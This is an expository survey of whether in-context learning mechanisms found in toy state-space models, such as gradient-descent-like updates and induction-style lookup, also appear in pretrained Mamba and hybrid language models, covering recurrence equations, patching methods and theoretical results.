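# Whether in-context learning mechanisms found in toy state-space models appear in pretrained Mamba and hybrid language models

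## In-context learning, state-space models and what counts as the same mechanism

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, which usually stay fixed when the model is used. The model can still get better at a task while it reads a prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning and have studied it mostly in transformers, the networks built on attention. State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba also learn in context, although they read text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory.

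Researchers understand fairly well how small state-space models (SSMs) trained on artificial tasks learn in context. Some of these models carry out a form of gradient descent in their state, and others store key-value pairs and look them up. These findings don't show that a Mamba model trained on natural text does either, and testing whether it does first requires defining "in-context learning" and "the same mechanism".

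The term has two senses, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of transformers at Anthropic, carefully separate. In the few-shot sense, a model learns in context if it answers better after examples. Take this prompt:

> sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:

After two English-to-French examples, the right continuation of "dog:" is "chien". Without those examples, the model has no reason to answer "dog:" in French, so any gain in accuracy comes from the prompt. Brown and colleagues popularized this sense of "in-context learning" with GPT-3.

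The other sense concerns loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Later tokens in a text are on average easier to predict than earlier ones, because there is more to go on:

> The inquest into the sinking of the Marguerite opened on Monday. […] Divers who examined the wreck of the

At the start of an article that mentions a ship called the Marguerite, a language model has little basis for predicting the name. By the last line the name is easy to predict, even though nobody has set the model a task. Olsson and colleagues measure this improvement by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th and averaging over many texts. A score of −0.4 would mean that the model gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average. They chose the two positions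 more or less arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

A model can do well at in-context learning in one sense and badly in the other. Keeping track of names and topic lowers the loss on later tokens, but a model that does this may still be unable to learn a new task from three examples. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the loss score doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. Few-shot accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model that already knows French may use the examples only to work out which of its skills to apply. In a toy experiment with a newly drawn random function, the model has no such skill to apply, which is one reason to be careful when comparing toy results with few-shot scores.

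### The Mamba recurrence

In an attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output at each token is a weighted sum of the values so far, with more weight on values whose keys better match the current query. The layer has to keep all the earlier keys and values, so its memory grows with the text, whereas a recurrent layer keeps only a fixed-size state. Gu and Dao (2023) describe this in *Mamba* as a trade-off in compression, since attention doesn't compress the context at all and a recurrent model's performance is limited by how well its state does.

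At each token, a Mamba layer first updates its state,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

and then computes its output from the new state:

$$y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is a single number, the value of one channel in the representation of token $t$. The state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers, and $y_t$ is the output for that channel. A layer has hundreds or thousands of channels, each with its own state.

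The current token affects this update in three ways. It sets $B_t$, which determines where in the state $x_t$ goes, and $C_t$, which determines which parts of the state reach the output. It also sets a positive step size $\Delta_t$, which governs forgetting. The decay is $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ with $A$ a fixed set of negative numbers, so every entry of $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A large $\Delta_t$ pushes the decay towards 0, which wipes the old state, and it also scales up the new input. A small $\Delta_t$ leaves the state nearly untouched and the token nearly ignored. In the simplest case, with a state of one number, Gu and Dao show that the whole update reduces to

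$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t,$$

where the token sets the gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. On a filler word like "um" a trained model could put $g_t$ at 0.01 and carry on as if the word weren't there.

Earlier SSMs used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step. Gu and Dao tested how this affects performance on selective copying, a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. A network with a fixed-parameter layer reached 18.3% accuracy, while the same network with token-dependent parameters reached 97.0%.

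Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with its immediate predecessors. In the Mamba model that *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) analyzes, the convolution spans four tokens, the current one and the three before it. This matters a good deal for in-context learning because it lets a layer write a key-value pair in one step. Suppose a first layer reads "cat sat" and should store the fact that "sat" followed "cat". Without the convolution, both $B_t$ and $x_t$ at "sat" depend on "sat" alone, so the layer can't store "sat" under the key "cat". With the convolution, the input at "sat" contains both words, so $B_t$ can reflect "cat" while $x_t$ carries "sat".

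Some SSMs don't need a separate filter for this. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the recurrence so that each update also includes the previous token's input, and adds constant offsets to $B$ and $C$. With both changes, its language models could do without the short convolution, which many had thought essential to recurrent models.

### The same layer as an attention matrix

The update is linear in the state, so one can write out what each past token contributes. Starting from an empty state, three steps give

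$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

The first token's contribution has decayed twice, the second's once and the third's not at all. Multiplying by $C$ gives the output at any position $i$ as a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j.$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived this form and pointed out that the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ make up an attention matrix. $C_i$ corresponds to the query, $B_j$ to the key and $x_j$ to the value.

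Ordinary attention has no counterpart to the product of decays in the middle. In attention, the match between two tokens depends on those tokens and perhaps on their distance, while in Mamba it also depends on every token in between. If each intervening token has a decay of 0.999, a token 500 positions back keeps about 61% of its weight, and at 0.99 it keeps less than 1%. A single token with a decay near zero, say at the boundary between two documents, removes almost all the weight of the tokens before it.

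Attention also passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one, whereas Mamba's weights can be negative and sum to anything. Mamba also has far more of these matrices. A Mamba layer typically has about a hundred times as many channels as a transformer layer has heads, and each channel's matrix is itself a sum of $N$ matrices, one for each number in the state. Counting all of those, Ali and colleagues put the difference at three orders of magnitude. All of a channel's weights also have to pass through its state of $N$ numbers, which can keep at most $N$ keys fully distinct. With more keys than that, looking up one pair also retrieves parts of others.

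The matrix form is an algebraic identity, so it holds for an untrained layer with random weights as well as for a trained one. It lets researchers use tools made for attention on Mamba, which is why Ali and colleagues wanted it, but it isn't evidence that any Mamba model has learned to look things up.

### Mamba-2, RWKV and hybrids

Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and gives each head a single decay number per token, whereas Mamba lets each coordinate of the state decay at its own rate. This simplifies the matrix form, which Lahoti and colleagues write as $(L \odot CB^\top)X$ for each head. The head matches every query (in $C$) with every key (in $B$), multiplies each match by the decay accumulated between the two tokens (in $L$), and applies the result to the values (in $X$). Without decay, this is linear attention, an older variant of attention that has no softmax.

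RWKV is another recurrent language model, developed from linear attention. Gu and Dao describe its 2023 version as a ratio of two SSMs whose decay is fixed after training, so the current token doesn't affect how fast the state decays. The attention-matrix view still applies to it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extended the derivation to RWKV and other gated recurrent layers.

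Many recent models use layers based on the delta rule. The state is then a matrix $S$ that maps keys to values, and before writing, the layer checks what the state already returns for the current key. In the version called Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out, the update amounts to

$$S_t = S_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}D_t k_t)\,k_t^\top,$$

where $D_t$ is the decay, $\beta_t$ the strength of the write, and the bracket the gap between the new value and the one already stored. Mamba would add a second value for a repeated key on top of the first. A delta-rule layer can replace it.

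Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention, in one of two layouts. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, write the parallel layout as

$$h_\ell = f^{\text{ssm}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + f^{\text{attn}}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

with $h_\ell$ now standing for the output of layer $\ell$, not for the recurrent state. Both components see the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs. Falcon-H1 works this way, with a Mamba-2 branch and an attention branch in every layer. In the sequential layout each layer is of one type only, and the types alternate. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has 18 layers of Gated DeltaNet (a delta-rule layer with one decay number per head) and 6 of attention.

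The largest current hybrids are sequential. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters and places a few attention layers among many Mamba-2 layers with 256 heads each. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. SemiAnalysis lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as repeating a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer twelve times. A finding about a small, pure Mamba model therefore needs more evidence before it can be applied to the recurrent models people now use, because attention can do the retrieval in a hybrid and the recurrent layers may never learn to do it.

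### The induction circuit in transformers

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is induction: having seen A followed by B, predict B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence that starts to repeat itself:

> The cat sat on the mat. The cat

A transformer that has seen "cat sat" can predict "sat" after a second "cat" by using two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies information from each token into the one after it, so the model's internal vector at the first "sat" also contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head (the induction head proper) uses that information to attend to the token that followed the first "cat". It then copies that token, "sat", which raises its probability as the next token.

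In another architecture, one would look for the same order of events, in which information about the key, "cat", moves to the position of the value, "sat", before it is used in a lookup. A transformer needs two layers for this, and earlier work by Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. In Mamba, the short convolution could in principle do the previous-token head's job within a single layer, but it takes experiments to show whether it does so in a trained model.

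Ordinary sentences are a poor test of induction because a model may have learned the answer in training. Gu and Dao illustrate induction with "Harry Potter". After seeing the name once, a model should predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears, but a model trained on internet text can do that without the earlier example. Olsson and colleagues therefore used sequences of random tokens, repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if, on these sequences, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely.

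### Ablation and patching

Watching a head attend to "sat" doesn't prove that the prediction depends on it. For that, researchers interfere with the model while it runs.

Ablation removes a component's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small transformers, in-context learning fell sharply, which is causal evidence that the heads matter. *Hymba (2024)*, which describes a parallel hybrid, reports that removing the SSM heads from the first layer drops accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, to the level of guessing. The heads are clearly necessary, but this result doesn't show what they compute, because later layers may simply fail on input unlike anything they received in training. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant if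 another component compensates for its loss.

Patching is more precise. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect:

> The cat sat on the mat. The cat
>
> The cat ran on the mat. The cat

Then the experimenter runs the first prompt again, replacing a single activation with its counterpart from the second. If the prediction shifts from "sat" towards "ran", that activation carried the information about which word followed "cat", and the model used it. Changing the first "cat" to "dog" tests for the key in the same way. Because the rest of the computation stays intact, general damage is less of a concern. Path patching, the variant that Wang and colleagues applied to Mamba, lets the replaced activation act only along chosen routes through the network and holds the other routes at their original values. The experimenter can then test which later component uses the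 information.

In a recurrent layer, the state after "mat" summarises all the tokens so far, so swapping the whole state shows that the layer matters but not which token supplied the information. Identifying the token requires patching what a single token writes into the state.

Researchers also copy activations between different kinds of prompts. For example, they may copy an activation from a prompt with worked examples into a prompt without any and see whether the model now does the task. Function vectors come from such experiments.

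### Three grades of correspondence

In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks arrive at similar mechanisms. Wang and colleagues point out that it covers several questions, including whether small models resemble large ones and whether one architecture resembles another. A toy SSM differs from a pretrained one in size and also in training data, which may well matter more, since the toy is trained on millions of examples of one task and the language model on a broad mix of text. The claim that a pretrained model does what the toy does can then mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before.

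The weakest claim is that the two models show the same behaviour. For example, both may complete repeated random sequences, or both may improve at about the same rate as examples accumulate. Tests of inputs and outputs are enough to establish this, but they can't settle how the models do it, because different algorithms often give the same answers. On a regression problem, gradient descent run for enough steps reaches the same solution as exact least squares. On a recall problem, a model may give similar answers whether it attaches the key to the value in advance, as the transformer's induction circuit does, or does the whole lookup within one layer when the query arrives (direct retrieval).

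A stronger claim is that the same information is in the same place in both models, and that both use it there. "Place" has to mean a role, such as "at the value token, before the state update", because layer 2 of a toy model has no obvious counterpart in a deep model. Patching can establish this claim. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a fact from the activations, shows on its own only that the information is present, and networks contain plenty of information that doesn't affect their output.

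The strongest claim is that both models run the same algorithm. Supporting it requires interventions on each step, from what the model stores to how it finds and uses that information, with results that match predictions made in advance from the proposed algorithm. It also requires test cases on which rival algorithms would behave differently. For example, changing the scale of the inputs or the number of examples should affect a model's errors differently if it performs gradient descent than if it uses a lookup table.

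Whether two algorithms are "the same" depends on how finely one describes them. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is reasonable if the algorithm is described as combining neighbouring tokens, storing the result as key and value, and looking it up later. At a more detailed level, a convolution and an attention head are different mechanisms, and Wang and colleagues note that they haven't measured the similarity quantitatively. Claims that two models use the same algorithm should state the level of description.

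None of the three grades measures how much of a model's in-context learning the mechanism accounts for. A large model may contain an exact copy of the toy model's circuit but rarely use it. Olsson and colleagues separately rated their evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and their evidence that induction heads account for most of it. For small attention-only transformers, they rated both as strong and causal. For large models, their evidence that induction heads account for most of it was only correlational. They argued for extending the result to large models partly because the measurements change smoothly with size, which makes a shared mechanism the simplest explanation. That may well be right for transformers of increasing size trained on similar text, but no such continuous series of models connects toy SSMs to pretrained ones, so the pretrained models need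 separate experiments.

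## Theory and small models trained on regression

The gradient-descent interpretation comes from experiments on linear regression. For each prompt, the experimenters draw a new weight vector $w$, which the model isn't shown. The model reads examples $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, then receives a new input $x_q$, the query, and has to output $w \cdot x_q$. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, the model can't recall the answer from training and has to estimate $w$ from the examples.

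Training uses gradient descent to update the model's weights. It is an open question whether the trained model does something similar in its state while it reads a single prompt.

### One gradient step as a running sum

Suppose someone solved the same problem with ordinary gradient descent. They would start from a guess $v$ for the hidden vector and measure its squared error on the $N$ examples:

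$$L(v) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - v\cdot x_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(v) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - v\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

A step of size $\eta$ moves $v$ against the gradient. If the first guess is $v = 0$, every prediction $v \cdot x_i$ is 0 and the error on each example is simply its label. One step then gives

$$v_1 = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad v_1\cdot x_q = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

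A recurrent layer can compute $v_1$ without forming a gradient, by adding $y_t x_t$ to its state at each example and multiplying the state by the query at the end. The Mamba recurrence does this when the decay is 1, the channel's input is the label, $B_t = x_t$ and $C = x_q$.

The formula on the right is also linear attention, a soft lookup with the inputs as keys and the labels as values. A network that computes this sum is therefore doing both one gradient step and a soft lookup, and no experiment could distinguish them. Gradient descent differs from a soft lookup only from the second step on, because the error then depends on an estimate that is no longer zero.

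### The delta rule

Online gradient descent takes a step after every example, starting from wherever the estimate then stands:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(y - v\cdot x)\,x.$$

This is the delta rule, the update used in Kimi Delta Attention, but without decay and with $x$ as the key and $y$ as the value. If the estimate already predicts the new example correctly, the bracketed term is zero and the estimate doesn't change. The running sum instead adds $\eta y x$ for every example, which is what the delta rule would add if its estimate were still zero.

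To illustrate the difference with one-dimensional inputs, let $w = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and let the prompt contain the example (1, 2) once and then (2, 4) three times.

| Example read | Undecayed sum | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (2, 4) | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| (2, 4) | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| (2, 4) | 2.6 | 1.61 |

Each example (2, 4) adds 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 to the sum, which passes the correct value of 2 and would keep growing with each further example. The delta rule adds 0.72, then 0.43, then 0.26. Each update multiplies the estimate's distance from 2 by 0.6, so the estimate converges to 2.

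With a step size of $\eta = 1/13$, the sum would equal 2, the correct value, after the four examples. But training fixes $\eta$ before the model sees the prompt, so the sum can be right only on average, for prompts whose length and input sizes are similar to those in training. If every input doubles, so does every label, and the sum becomes four times as large although $w$ hasn't changed. Experimenters can use this to tell the two algorithms apart without examining the model's internals.

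Mamba's architecture also makes one of them much easier than the other. Multiplying out the delta rule gives

$$v \leftarrow (I - \eta\,x x^\top)\,v + \eta\,y\,x,$$

in which the matrix $xx^\top$ mixes the coordinates of the state. Mamba's decay acts on each coordinate separately, so with inputs of more than one dimension a single Mamba layer can't carry out this update in general. The running sum needs nothing that Mamba lacks.

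### Recurrent networks that find the gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues had shown that a linear attention layer trained on regression learns the one-step solution. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, asked whether recurrent networks learn it too. A plain linear recurrence can't multiply $x$ by $y$, so their network has multiplicative gates before and after the recurrence. They first constructed weights that make this network reproduce linear attention exactly. Some units retain everything they receive and accumulate the products of keys and values. Others retain nothing from earlier steps and hold only the current query. The output gate multiplies the two groups together.

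They then trained the network from scratch on prompts of 12 examples, with three-dimensional inputs and outputs. Its loss was 0.0945, against 0.0947 for one gradient step of the best possible size. Similar losses alone are weak evidence that the network implements this step, but it consists only of sums and products, so its response to a single token is a polynomial whose coefficients can be calculated. For the first output, only the coefficients of $x_1^2y_1$, $x_2^2y_1$ and $x_3^2y_1$ were appreciably different from zero (the subscripts number the coordinates). All three were about 0.068, and the optimal gradient step has the same three terms with coefficients of 0.0676. Because the formulas agree, the match extends beyond the inputs used in training. This is good evidence that the network implements the gradient step, though the network is much simpler than Mamba and has a fixed decay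 for each unit.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained older kinds of recurrent network on the task. The GRU, a gated network from 2014 with a nonlinear recurrence, can't implement linear attention even when stacked. But it did best of all the networks they compared, and with enough parameters it beat the single gradient step. Good performance on in-context regression therefore doesn't show that a recurrent network uses this mechanism.

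Sushma, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Models Can Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built an SSM whose state is the gradient itself. From a fixed starting estimate $w_0$, the state accumulates

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + (w_0\cdot x_t - y_t)\,x_t,$$

and at the query the output applies the whole accumulated gradient to $w_0$ in one step. The bracket looks like the one in the delta rule, but $w_0$ stays put while the examples come in. With $w_0 = 0$ the state is the running sum again, with its sign reversed.

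In their construction, Sushma and colleagues put a small attention mechanism with a sliding window of three tokens in front of the recurrence. They added it because, when inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens, the layer has to multiply $y_t$ by the $x_t$ from the previous token and also needs the next input to make a prediction. When trained from random weights, the augmented layer learned the parameters they had derived. In a later version of the paper, removing either the window or the multiplication at the output roughly doubled the loss. In that version, they also acknowledge that the exact equivalence depends on a token layout that places the input, its label and the next input inside each window.

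In Mamba, the short convolution can serve as this window if its filter spans both the input and its label. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, proved that when the label comes $K$ steps after its input, a one-layer SSM with fixed decay fails if the filter spans only $K$ tokens, whatever the size of its state, but can succeed if the filter spans $K+1$. They also trained Mamba-2 on a task with feedback delayed by 16 steps. Its performance improved only once the filter reached 17 tokens, and adding a second layer didn't change that threshold.

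A four-token filter is enough for toy prompts in which each label directly follows its input. In a text prompt, the label may come at the end of a twenty-word sentence. A layer would then depend on earlier layers to bring the input and label together, and none of these one-layer constructions describes that step.

Sushma and colleagues get further gradient steps by stacking layers. A second step starts from a non-zero estimate $v$, and its direction is

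$$\sum_i (y_i - v\cdot x_i)\,x_i = \sum_i y_i x_i - \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)v.$$

Each layer therefore keeps a second running sum, of $x_ix_i^\top$, and uses it to subtract the effect of the previous layer's estimate. A deep recurrent model could correct its own errors this way even if no single layer follows the delta rule.

### A proof for one Mamba layer

These networks only resemble Mamba. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed Mamba's own recurrence, with its token-dependent $B$ and $C$, in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*. They proved that training leads it to emulate online gradient descent on this task.

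The model is a single layer with no short convolution. Each token holds an input and its label, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_q, 0)$. The hidden vector $w$ and all inputs come from a standard $d$-dimensional Gaussian, and the labels contain no noise. The matrices that produce $B$ and $C$ start random, and gradient descent trains them to minimize the expected value of $\tfrac12(\hat y_q - y_q)^2$, where $\hat y_q$ is the model's prediction.

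With high probability, the theorem states, training converges to a solution in which the part of the state that the query reads, here called $h$, follows

$$h_t = \alpha h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,y_t x_t, \qquad \alpha = 2^{-1/N}.$$

The prediction is then a weighted sum over the examples,

$$\hat y_q = x_q\cdot\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{i+1}\beta\,y_{N-i}\,x_{N-i},$$

and the expected loss is at most

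$$\frac{3d(d+1)}{2N}.$$

Over a prompt of $N$ examples, the decay reduces the first example's weight to about half that of the last. The constant $\beta$ depends on $N$ and $d$ and is close to 2 for long prompts. It corrects for the running average starting at zero and reaching only half its full value by the end of the prompt.

With $d = 4$, a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2. The bound drops below 2 only after 15 examples. At 30 examples the bound is 1.0 and the solution's exact loss is 0.295, so the bound is rather loose. Exact least squares would have no error after four examples, because the labels have no noise. The trained layer gets the right direction and roughly the right length for $w$, but its loss falls only in proportion to $1/N$.

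The most important of the proof's several assumptions concerns forgetting. Jiang and colleagues zero the weights that make Mamba's step size depend on the token and use a constant $\Delta = (\ln 2)/N$, so that every token causes the same decay, at a rate suited to the prompt's length. They argue that the symmetry of the data should shrink those weights towards zero anyway. In a simulation that left the weights free, their norm fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs. This supports the simplification for Gaussian regression, but natural text has no such symmetry.

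The theorem also requires a small learning rate, a prompt length at least of order $d$, and a state whose size grows roughly as $d^2$. The last condition seems necessary for the proof more than for the model, since simulations with $d = 4$ and states of only 8 to 20 numbers came close to the predicted loss. Placing $x$ and $y$ in one token is a more serious restriction, because the layer then doesn't have to pair each input with its label.

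Jiang and colleagues call the mechanism a variant of online gradient descent, on the strength of rewriting the update as

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,(\beta\,y_t x_t - h_{t-1}).$$

This update has the form of an online method, with one step of fixed size per example. The bracket contains the gap between the state and the vector $\beta y_t x_t$, rather than $y_t - h_{t-1}\cdot x_t$, the error that the current estimate makes on the new example. Each step therefore moves the state a little towards the new $\beta y_t x_t$, which produces a decayed average of these vectors. The average points towards $w$ because $y x$ has mean $w$ when the inputs are standard Gaussians. The model never uses its own prediction in these updates, and Jiang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-gradient".

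In the scalar case with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the same four examples give states of 0.2, 0.98, 1.68 and 2.31, and the state would approach 8 if (2, 4) kept repeating. Decay stops the state from growing forever but doesn't bring it to the right value.

Strictly speaking, the update is online gradient descent on $\tfrac12\lVert h - \beta y x\rVert^2$, a loss that measures how far the state is from the latest product. The term usually refers to descent on prediction error, and in that sense the update amounts to a single gradient step from zero with more weight on recent examples. The difference from transformers that Jiang and colleagues describe is therefore small. Both models sum $y_i x_i$, the transformer with nearly equal weights and Mamba with decaying ones. Equal weights are slightly better for this task. With $d = 10$ and 70 examples, the best linear attention layer has a loss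 of 0.679 and the Mamba solution 0.702.

They also conclude that S4, an earlier SSM whose parameters are the same for every token, can't truly learn in context because it only adds up its inputs with fixed weights. That holds for the layer alone. Zucchet and colleagues' network also has fixed decay, but the gates around its recurrence provide the multiplication that the S4 layer lacks.

### Reading out the answer layer by layer

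One such step can't explain how well deeper models do. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer Mamba with about 9.5 million parameters on regression with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. Its error closely followed that of least squares at every prompt length up to 40, as did that of a 12-layer transformer of equal size. An S4 model of the same size did much worse.

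To see how Mamba reaches its answer, Grazzi and colleagues tested what it would predict if it stopped after each layer. They took the trained model's decoder, which maps the last layer's activations to a number, and applied it to the activations after every layer. They corrected the result with one scale factor and one offset, fitted on ten held-out queries per task, then measured the error on 40 further queries. They repeated this for 128 tasks. A probe with two free parameters can hardly solve the regression by itself, so if the prediction after layer 12 is accurate, the activations there must already encode a good answer.

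On linear regression, the logarithm of the error fell almost linearly from the first layer to the last, so each layer removed about the same fraction of the remaining error. Gradient descent does the same once its slowest directions dominate. The pattern also appeared in the transformer and on sparse regression, where only some of the inputs matter. On the small neural network task, however, the error began to fall only after some layers, and on decision trees it stayed high through more than half of the layers.

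Grazzi and colleagues then ran gradient descent on the same problems for 24 iterations, one per Mamba layer, with the theoretically best step size for each task. They did the same with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which helps when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, as they did here. Mamba beat both methods.

The result is good evidence that a regression-trained Mamba improves its answer gradually with depth, and it counts against each layer performing one plain gradient step. If Mamba runs an iterative method, it is faster than the two tested. The probe can't identify the method, because many iterative methods produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Identifying it would require an intervention, such as changing the estimate at layer 10 and checking whether layer 11 corrects it by the amount a given algorithm predicts.

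With 160 examples in the prompt, four times as many as in training, the error fell until the middle layers, which held a good solution, and then rose in the later ones. Neither Mamba nor the transformer did noticeably better with more than 40 examples. A general-purpose optimiser would benefit from the extra data, or at least not do worse, so what the later layers do seems to depend on the prompt length used in training.

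All of these measurements come from models trained only on regression. Grazzi and colleagues also tested pretrained Mamba language models in the same work, but they measured only accuracy on language tasks and did not probe any language model layer by layer.

### Other accounts of the same layer

Since 2025, several groups have described in-context learning in SSMs without relying on gradient descent. Their accounts are partly the same computation in different words.

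Arda and colleagues treat regression as the updating of a belief about $w$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels and a prior covariance $\Sigma$ for $w$, the best possible estimate is

$$\hat w = \Big(\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1} + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

The sum on the right is the familiar one, and the inverse matrix corrects for the number and spread of the inputs. A single layer with fixed weights can't compute that inverse, so its weights can depend only on how long ago an example appeared. Arda and colleagues proved that the best weights of this kind decay exponentially, provided one counts the errors made throughout the prompt and not just at the end. Decay helps even though $w$ stays the same and no example goes out of date, because weights small enough for a long prompt make the estimate far too small near the start of the prompt. Linear attention can only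 average evenly over a window, and its excess error is at least 15% higher than with exponential decay as prompts grow long.

They compared this with trained models on two simple estimation tasks, one where the ideal weights were uniform and one where they decayed exponentially. On both tasks, a one-layer Mamba-2 learned decaying weights and a one-layer transformer learned flatter ones, and each did worse on the task that didn't suit it. Initializing each model with a bias toward the other pattern largely closed the gap, so both architectures can represent either solution but differ in which they learn more easily. Mamba-2's preference for decaying weights is consistent with the decayed average that Jiang and colleagues derived, although they imposed the decay and Mamba-2 learned it here. The result doesn't show whether Mamba-2 takes a gradient step or computes an approximate Bayesian estimate,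 since the decayed sum is both.

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make a bolder claim, that SSMs trained on many tasks become optimal filters. Their prompts are time series: a hidden quantity $z$ changes from step to step, and the model sees noisy measurements of it and has to predict the next one. For a process with known parameters, the optimal method is the Kalman filter, which moves its estimate forward in time and then corrects it by a fraction of the surprise:

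$$\hat z_t = F\hat z_{t-1} + K_t\,(x_t - G F\hat z_{t-1}).$$

Here $F$ describes how the hidden quantity evolves, $G$ how it produces the measurement $x_t$, and $K_t$ how much weight the new measurement gets. The filter subtracts its own prediction from the measurement, so it is closer to the delta rule than to the decayed average of Jiang and colleagues.

Zhang and Xing show that a selective SSM can represent this filter, but their simplified layer can use any transition matrix, whereas Mamba's is diagonal. Their main theorem is that the model approaches the best possible predictor if the network is sufficiently expressive, training tasks are unlimited and training reaches the global optimum. That result is not very surprising under those conditions, and we can infer little from it about what a model learns in a real training run.

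Their second theorem is stronger. If the measurement noise is correlated over time, the optimal filter beats any method that fits the data as if the noise were independent, and the advantage grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Zhang and Xing present this as a separation from gradient descent, which they equate with such fitting. But the disadvantage comes from the wrong assumption about the noise, and a gradient-based learner whose loss modelled the correlation wouldn't have it. The pooled predictor that represents the transformer in their comparison is also little more than a shrunken average of past measurements. The theorem still suggests a useful experiment, which is to reorder the examples and see whether the model's prediction changes, as a filter's can but that of plain least squares can't.

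Both remaining accounts concern the dependence of forgetting on the current token, which Jiang and colleagues switched off. In *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025) study labels of the form $y = g(u\cdot x)$ plus a little noise, where $g$ is a fixed polynomial and the direction $u$ changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to find $u$ from the examples, which they call test-time feature learning.

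The running sum can fail completely on such a task. For example, if $g(z) = z^3 - 3z$ and the inputs are Gaussian, the average of $y x$ is exactly zero, so adding up $y_i x_i$ yields no information about $u$ however many examples there are. But $g(z)$ exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2, so the inputs with large labels all lie in the direction of $u$. A layer that gives more weight to examples with large labels can therefore recover $u$. Mamba's gate can supply that weight because it is a nonlinear function of the token, which contains the label.

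Oh and colleagues prove that a one-layer Mamba followed by a small feedforward network learns this class of tasks, and that it needs fewer examples in the prompt than known analyses of linear transformers require. They fix the gate's weights in advance so that it responds only to the label, supply products of input coordinates as features, and train the Mamba layer with a single gradient step. Because the gate's weights are fixed, the proof does not show whether ordinary training would produce a gate of this kind.

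*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where training does produce the gate. The task is binary classification, and some examples in each prompt are corrupted with an extra pattern and have unreliable labels. In a one-layer Mamba trained on such prompts, the match between $B$ and $C$ picks out examples that resemble the query, and the gate gives almost no weight to examples with the extra pattern. Among the clean examples, the weight falls exponentially with distance from the query.

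If training included enough corrupted examples, this model can tolerate prompts in which most examples are corrupted. For linear attention, which is the same layer without the gate, the guarantee holds only up to half of the examples. In simulations, Mamba's error stayed below 1% with nearly 80% of the examples corrupted, while linear attention failed above 50%. The corruption at test time has to resemble the corruption in training, so the model has not learned to detect bad data in general.

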